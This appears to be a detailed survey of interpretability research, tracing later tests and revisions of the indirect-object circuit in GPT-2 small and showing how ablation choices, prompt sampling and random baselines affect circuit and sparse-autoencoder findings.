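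Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a theoretical position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If that is correct, Goodfire could be right about neurons even if the residual stream has as much superposition as researchers thought.

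The choice of test text is a further concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, and asks for tests on text that provokes it: gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, strange tokens and attempts to bypass safety training. A neuron with one clear meaning in ordinary prose might do something else in such text. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could also hide large damage to rare abilities.

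The dispute is unresolved, and testing its parts requires different materials. Checking whether the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape requires the original InceptionV1 weights, which are public. Testing the account of how neurons grow requires new training runs. Anyone can test the 90% figure on the public weights of Qwen3-32B after defining what counts as one job, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so.

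## Four years of tests of one circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of repeated reanalysis concerns the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues published the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), along with their code. In late 2026, other teams were still running new experiments on it in the same model.

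### The circuit as first published

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the indirect object averaged 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

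The 26 heads that do this fall into seven groups. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same using the previous-token heads' marks |
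| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

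Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output along only some of its routes through the model. They ran each sentence again with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Then they ran the original sentence, replacing one head's output on its direct route to the logits with its output from the three-name version. The other heads still received its usual output. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They next searched for the heads that influence the name movers, and repeated the process back to the first layers.

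The team was surprised to find backup heads. When it disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name.

The team tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, leaving the model's feed-forward blocks intact throughout. To test faithfulness, they ablated everything else outside the circuit, and it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Their completeness test is stricter than the ratio that Arora and colleagues use. It requires the circuit and the whole model to perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both, whichever heads those are. The circuit passed when the team removed random sets or entire groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set, one head at a time, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference.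 For minimality, they showed that every head in the circuit contributes at least 1% of the original logit difference under some combination of removals.

A cruder circuit with about half the heads came even closer to the model's average score, but did worse when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads. Wang and colleagues reported these results. They also reported that the model cannot do the task without the feed-forward blocks after the first layer, whose role they had not worked out.

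### Copy suppression

It was unclear why a model would have heads that lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where its role is easier to see. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

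The team checked this against the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When the team deleted everything else the head does, these two behaviours preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

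In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. This suppression hurts performance on the task, but the same behaviour reduces the model's loss on text in general. It also explains part of the backup effect. Disabling the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the negative heads. Backup heads work differently, and the team could not fully explain what triggers them.

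This reinterprets the 2022 measurements, which still hold. The hedging idea may be partly right, because removing head 10.7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn, however, that this could be incidental. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, another public model family.

### A dispute about patching along directions

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name (first or second). Because this signal has only two values, it could lie along a single direction in the model's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for that direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended.

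They found one in an unlikely place, the feed-forward block of layer 8, which contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching along this one direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. A toy network shows how a part can have more effect than the whole. It has three hidden units, which take the values *x*, 0 and *x* for an input *x*, and its output is

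$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the network simply copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. Now take a run on the input 1 and patch in the input 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The difference of 4 in the first unit spreads over both, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The patch succeeds through a route that the network never normally uses.

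To check whether this had happened in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that cannot affect the block's output, and the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they did the same with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the published circuit would place the position signal, the effect dropped only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.) The experiment therefore supported the circuit but cast doubt on the method. It may also explain why edits can change a fact in layers that do not seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues had found.

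Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argued that good directions fail the test too. In the toy network, the third unit clearly carries the signal, but when they removed the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, patching 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

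This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it doesn't rescale the trimmed direction. Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to unit length. Doing the same here brings the answer back to 5, contrary to the larger discrepancy predicted in a footnote of the reply. The misleading direction would also pass the test after rescaling, since only one direction can affect a single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

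Wu and colleagues also object to how the effect was measured. The patch in the feed-forward block removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so three contributions of this size would change the answer. The teams agree about the numbers. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the search, with about 4% of answers changed in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream.

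The position signal enters mostly through the attention heads of layer 8, and leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 did the most damage, as the 2022 account predicts. But a direction in 8.6 alone changed no answers, and one across both heads changed fewer than 20%. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the published circuit includes. Counting changed answers probably exaggerates how widely it is spread, since a head that supplies a fifth of the signal may change no answers on its own.

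### Two orders of names

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used sparse autoencoders to trace how the model completes two versions of the sentence, one beginning "When Mary and John" and the other "When John and Mary". The answer is "Mary" in both. Seven of the ten heads they identified appear in the 2022 circuit in the same roles.

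The features inside those heads differed between the versions. The model uses a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, and one for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first. Ge and colleagues analysed only one sentence in each order and call their interpretation non-rigorous.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports earlier findings with a larger set of sentences, balanced across both name orders and 15 wordings. The circuits for individual sentences in GPT-2 small split cleanly into two clusters by name order, while wording made no clear difference. Name mover head 9.9 does the same job in both clusters but responds to different incoming signals in each. The 2022 diagram therefore combines two mechanisms that share the same heads.

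### Sentences the algorithm cannot handle

If the model discards repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the milk, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. Errors rose as predicted, but the proposed algorithm doesn't explain how the model still got 77% right.

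Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
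| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the whole model on sentences that its algorithm should not be able to solve, because of how the experimenters did the ablation. In the whole model, the duplicate-token heads can respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The experimenters kept only the paths at the second "John" and ablated the rest, so the circuit always suppressed "John", which happened to give the correct answer.

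Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for these sentences. They found all the same heads, and the circuits shared 92% of the connections for two mentions of "Mary" and 85% for three. The heads therefore generalise further than the algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to them.

The object that John hands over also affects accuracy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of sentences about "the keys" but on 7.5% of those about seven other objects. Their test is stricter than the one from 2022, because the model passes only if its next word is the right name. If it continues "gave the keys to" with "the", it fails even if it ranks "Mary" far above "John". Across five random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. Their first explanation was a feature labelled "cryptographic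 keys", which was the one most strongly associated with failure, but deleting it did not improve accuracy, and it ranked first with only one of the five seeds.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small occasionally prefers the wrong name in the standard sentences. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it chooses Courtney instead of Sara. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues asked whether circuits make the same mistakes. They found 884 errors by the model in 100,000 sentences and measured how often a circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

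They tested the 2022 circuit and three that automated methods had extracted. All three methods aim to match the model's output probabilities, whether or not its answer is right. With average activations in place of the ablated parts, the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Match when model is right | Match when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
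| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so in nearly 85% of the model's errors the 2022 circuit gave the right answer.

Average faithfulness didn't reveal this because the model's errors are so rare. A circuit that matched all of the model's right answers and none of its wrong ones would still agree with it on 99.1% of sentences. The average logit difference is even less sensitive. If the model averaged −0.5 on its errors, the circuit averaged +0.5 on the same sentences, and the two agreed exactly everywhere else, their overall averages would differ by less than 0.01, compared with a typical value of about 3.5. Averaging probably also affected which heads were included in the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose heads by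 their average effect on the logit difference, so they could easily have missed a head that matters in only a few odd sentences.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap. On a set of science exam questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B wrongly answered 38.4% of the examples used to extract a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors may also be answers that a model prefers by small margins, which any disturbance might reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. This narrowed several of the gaps on the exam questions, but the 2022 circuit still matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

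A search for what the 2022 circuit lacked then selected 63 additions from 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, these additions raised the circuit's match with the full model from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and lowered it from 99.34% to 98.93% on right answers. Random additions of a similar kind reached between 17% and 41% on errors, and biasing the circuit towards the subject's name reached 20%. So neither enlarging the circuit nor making it choose the wrong name more often is enough to explain the improvement.

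The larger circuit matched the model's errors on 137 more sentences and its right answers on 106 fewer. This net gain of 31 in 26,000 would barely change an overall agreement score. On a further 5,200 sentences, the loss on right answers was 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 the team had meant to allow.

Zhang and colleagues traced how those 137 errors arise. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. When the team replaced that information with what the heads would have picked up from the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Other restored heads, in the first layer, change how the model represents the correct name, so later heads retrieve it less well. This change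 alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The object has no role in the algorithm from 2022, yet two teams with different measures have now found that it affects the answer. Nobody yet knows which property of "bone" or "keys" is responsible, and the larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors. The figures also depend on the ablation. With activations from other sentences instead of averages, the original circuit matched 40.6% of errors but only 91.2% of right answers. (Other researchers have run a multiverse analysis of the same task, trying every defensible combination of such settings.)

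### What is left of the 2022 account

None of these studies overturned the circuit. Most of its claims needed some revision:

| Claim in 2022 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name movers copy the answer, and S-inhibition heads steer them | Confirmed with several methods |
| Four S-inhibition heads carry the position signal | Refined: more heads take part, and the features depend on name order |
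| Negative heads hedge against mistakes | Reinterpreted as copy suppression |
| The model discards repeated names | Narrowed to sentences that repeat only one name |
| The circuit accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task | Narrowed to the model's right answers |

The last revision matters most for using circuits to diagnose failures. It came four years after publication, although the weights and code had been public all along and the experiment needed only a small model.

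The circuit drew so much attention partly because the model is small, each sentence has one right answer, and Wang and colleagues described the circuit head by head. That description makes the circuit useful even to researchers who aren't studying indirect objects. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit, calls the task "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature", and uses it to check that the toolkit finds the right components. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests predictions about ablations on the three groups of name movers, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit because other researchers had already established the heads' roles. Researchers have also looked for the same circuit in the Pythia models.

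Treating the 2022 description as an answer key risks penalizing methods for correct findings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a method for finding backup heads by whether it picks out the eight published ones. But Wang and colleagues had taken only the eight most influential heads after disabling the name movers, so a method that found a genuine ninth would score lower. Similarly, a search that recovered the heads behind the model's mistakes would score worse against the original 26.

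## How much results depend on the analyst's choices

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To calculate that figure, they had to choose what to switch off, what to replace it with and how to average over sentences, and another careful team could have chosen differently. Because the weights and code are public, later researchers could keep the model fixed, change these choices and measure how much the result changed.

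### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six decisions behind any such ablation experiment:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons.
2. Whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them.
3. What to substitute: zeros, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt.
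4. Whether to ablate at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one.
6. Whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all six decisions in the same way.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the 2022 circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, substituted averages and treated each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This is awkward because ablating connections is arguably the fairer test, given that the 2022 paper specifies the circuit as a set of connections. Substituting values from other prompts lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations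 gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit scores 89%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method gives great weight to sentences on which the model is nearly undecided, because it divides by a number close to zero. On a few sentences the score ran to tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model much better on average than sentence by sentence.

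A toy example suggests that it sometimes makes no sense to ask which of these scores is correct. Researchers can compile a small program into a transformer's weights, so that they know the right circuit in advance. One such model computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt preserves this information, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros destroys the information, which makes the connection look essential.

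ACDC's developers had tested their automated method for finding circuits and two others on this model, and none fully recovered the "correct" circuit. But their reference circuit was based on replacing values in the model with zeros, whereas the methods substituted values from other prompts. When the reference circuit was based on the same substitution, and two of the methods were adapted to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Neither reference circuit is wrong, because the choice of replacement values changes what is tested. For the sentence about Mary and John, using zeros tests how the model does the whole task, including how it works out that a name should come next. Using averages leaves that step intact and tests how the model picks the name.

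### How steady the estimates are

Even when everyone agrees on the settings, the result depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Automated methods usually score each connection by its effect on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured these effects exactly for each prompt in GPT-2 small. For a given connection, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact measurement is slow, so most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

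The team then made 100 artificial datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections with 72 in common score 0.56, which is the 72 shared connections divided by the 128 that appear in either circuit. The average across three models and three tasks was about the same (0.561). Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average score of 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 on the resampling test.

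Changing the settings had larger effects. The team ran seven versions of the search on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. On a task where the model has to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts. Yet some of those six had hardly any connections in common, and one scored only 0.086 against the most typical circuit. The lowest score on indirect objects was 0.071, but this is weaker evidence. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that match the model so poorly would be expected to differ from one another.

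Two problems could produce this instability. The estimates may be noisy, which more prompts and better approximations would help with, or several circuits may fit the behaviour equally well, so that no amount of data would narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues note that their measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis, in which the analyst runs every defensible combination of settings, to deal with this kind of flexibility. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) applied the method to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, partly for legal reasons. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include. But that documentation is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same model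 and software, would submit an incompatible circuit.

Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the search for a circuit optimises | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating circuits | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

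Only five of the ablation methods use corrupted prompts, so those two rows together give 5 × 4 + 2, or 22, combinations. Multiplying by the seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds gives 1,540 searches. Each search has 12 combinations of metric and threshold, which makes 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and no circuit met the threshold in the other 8,279.

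Mahale had timestamped the plan and its pass marks before the main run, and had drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could pass for a surprise. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the circuit mainly lies and how large it is. Nine different claims came out:

| Main location | Size | Specifications | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Distributed | 3,107 | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
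| Late layers | Sparse | 2,153 | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late layers | Moderate | 657 | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late layers | Distributed | 489 | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early layers | Sparse | 477 | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle layers | Moderate | 283 | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle layers | Sparse | 269 | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| Middle layers | Distributed | 90 | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
| Early layers | Moderate | 36 | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

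The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here *N* is 7,561 and *n* is the number of specifications behind each claim *c*. The fraction is the probability that the two specifications agree. Because the numbers are so large, it nearly equals the sum of the squared shares. For example, the chance that both specifications give the most common claim is about 0.4109 × 0.4109, or 0.169. The last column adds up to 0.2685, so the two disagree about 73.15% of the time. The exact formula gives 73.16% (reported by Mahale as 73.2%), compared with a pass mark of 20%.

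The circuits barely overlapped, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04. Mahale also checked whether any claim had enough support to file. The most lenient of three standards required support from 80% of specifications, but the most common claim had support from 41.1%.

### What circuit size does to these figures

The two most common claims place the same behaviour in the early layers and in the late layers. They may conflict less than they seem to, although Mahale calls them contradictory. About two thirds of the specifications behind the early-layer claim selected 10,000 connections, nearly a third of all the connections in the model, while the late-layer claim comes from very small circuits. A handful of connections near the output could easily be part of a huge circuit that lies mostly in the early layers. The 2022 circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 11, so a claim that names only the main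 location is a coarse summary of it.

Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap figure. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 cannot have an overlap above 0.001, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Such pairs make up about 18% of the total.

Mahale controlled for circuit size, which distorts the results, by comparing only circuits with the same number of connections. Pairs of specifications then gave different main locations 27.1% of the time. This is probably the fairest single figure in the study. It is much lower than 73.2%, but it still means that more than one in four pairs of analysts would send a regulator to different parts of the model.

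The flip rate would have stayed high even if analysts had agreed on any one convention. Holding the metric constant lowered it from 73.2% to 59.4%, while holding any other single choice constant lowered it by about 3 percentage points at most. Holding the seed constant made almost no difference.

The comparison with chance is more encouraging, and it shows that the search methods pick up something real about GPT-2 small. Mahale drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the real circuits. Among circuits of equal size, claims from the real ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and claims from the random ones 42.3%. The advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. With 20 connections, for example, the rates were 33.8% and 66.2%. Overall, claims from the random sets disagreed less often (67.7%) than those from the real circuits, but a random set of 1,000 or more connections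 touches every component in the model, so it always produces the same claim.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version on Pythia-160M, which has a different architecture, but had not run it by publication. Mahale devised the claim categories, although moving the size boundaries by a factor of two in either direction left the flip rate between 72% and 75%. A more serious weakness is that the threshold discarded circuits unevenly. Nearly all specifications passed under one metric but only 22% did under another, so the first metric supplied 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%. A different mix of metrics would have given a different headline number.

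### Several circuits for one behaviour

An earlier experiment shows that analysts could disagree even with perfect measurements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these two methods always give the same output through different intermediate steps.

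The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the team to test every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For one circuit, the team found several consistent interpretations of what its units compute. The team also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched their intermediate steps. Both algorithms scored perfectly on an intervention-based test, each in more than one location. Because the team enumerated the possibilities instead of sampling them, noise cannot explain the result. As with the networks that perform group multiplication, a good match with one algorithm does not rule out another.

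*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives an even smaller example, in which further experiments can remove the ambiguity. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits does not help choose between them. When the input is 0 but A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B outputs 0, because A has no effect in it. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both units.

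Anyone can try such an experiment on a model with public weights. But in a real model, researchers seldom know in advance which intervention will distinguish between two explanations, and in the XOR network even a fairly demanding intervention failed to do so.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any circuit that works may be enough for predicting or steering a model, but claiming to have found the algorithm the model uses requires ruling out the alternatives.

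### Different circuits, same mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuits differ only in unimportant details, using a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads five words followed by a target word and ten distracting words. It then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

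The circuits looked different when compared by their connections. In the largest model, circuits from two searches within the same band had a Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for searches in different bands. The difference is small but consistent, and a researcher might infer from it that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

To test that, the team took the connections that every condition shared, added those found in only one band, and measured how much the additions helped in each band. In a made-up example, the shared connections alone give 40% accuracy, and adding those found only for rare words raises it to 60% on rare words and 58% on common ones. The additions therefore help common words 90% as much as rare words (18 points compared with 20). The real ratios ranged from 81% to 97%. Connections that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits'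 accuracy in every model but the smallest.

Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They also checked that their tests could detect real specialization by training small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests detected the difference, which makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing. One observation fits that result less well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The team attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern did not recur in a second task.

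Mahale argues that the multiverse circuits are not interchangeable in this way. If they were, they should get the same sentences right and the same sentences wrong. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, but some agreement is bound to happen by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 80 sentences out of 100, with unrelated errors, will both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

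$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for unrelated ones. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose a threshold that gave working circuits. In every model but the smallest, all the circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale kept the circuits from every setting, however accurate they were. The small ones were right about half of the time, and there is little reason to expect two circuits performing at chance to give the same answers. But low accuracy cannot fully explain the disagreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even where accuracy reached 95%, with the circuits' few errors falling on different sentences.

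So low overlap between two circuits is not enough to show that they are different mechanisms, and high average accuracy is not enough to show that they are the same. An obvious next step would be to run the transfer test on Mahale's better circuits.

### Scores for features

Analysts who use sparse autoencoders face similar choices. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to examine by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model writes a description of a feature based on passages in which the feature is active. Another predicts from the description where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Researchers use these scores to argue that one autoencoder design is better than another.

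van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four parts of this procedure on two public models: the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For all four scoring methods they tried, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. In one case on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone produced 59% of the variation and the design less than 7%.

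Scores should depend partly on the text, since a feature for computer code ought to score badly on Wikipedia, but they were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text. Average scores were fairly steady throughout, which hid this inconsistency. For three of the scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Anyone choosing individual features to study or to steer a model should probably repeat the draw first.

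In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) deliberately searched for disruptive input changes and found that swapping one word for a synonym could also replace many of an autoencoder's 20 most active features. However, 21% of these swaps also changed the model's own next-word prediction, so the instability does not necessarily come from the autoencoder.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

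Analysts could all agree on a finding that isn't real. Researchers can check for this by applying a method to a system in which there is nothing to find. The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small brain regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions seemed to respond. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests where no effect exists will yield about 50 false positives.

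The equivalent in interpretability is a neural network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. They replaced all the weights in some versions, and all but the embeddings in others, with random numbers of a similar size. They also used the models' published checkpoints from before training began.

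Features from the random models had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, particularly in the larger models. As a stricter control, the team fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent identity. This control scored near chance, as it should.

The control suggests that a random network can look interpretable because it still responds to "Tuesday" in a fairly consistent way whenever the word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The description "fires on the word Tuesday" is then accurate, but the feature is not a result of training. Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates trained models from random ones. In later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Sparse autoencoders may therefore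 find learned concepts in trained models, but a high average score is not evidence that they have.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random starting values, or allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from where they began. These handicapped autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

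| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts in the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the version with limited movement, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so it is less random than it sounds. A second experiment avoids this weakness by using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four popular autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The best design recovered 43%.

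### Testing against random networks

The remedy proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a significance test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records how well the explanation scores. The researcher then randomises the network *B* times, applies the same method to each copy and counts how many score at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score as well}}{B + 1}$$

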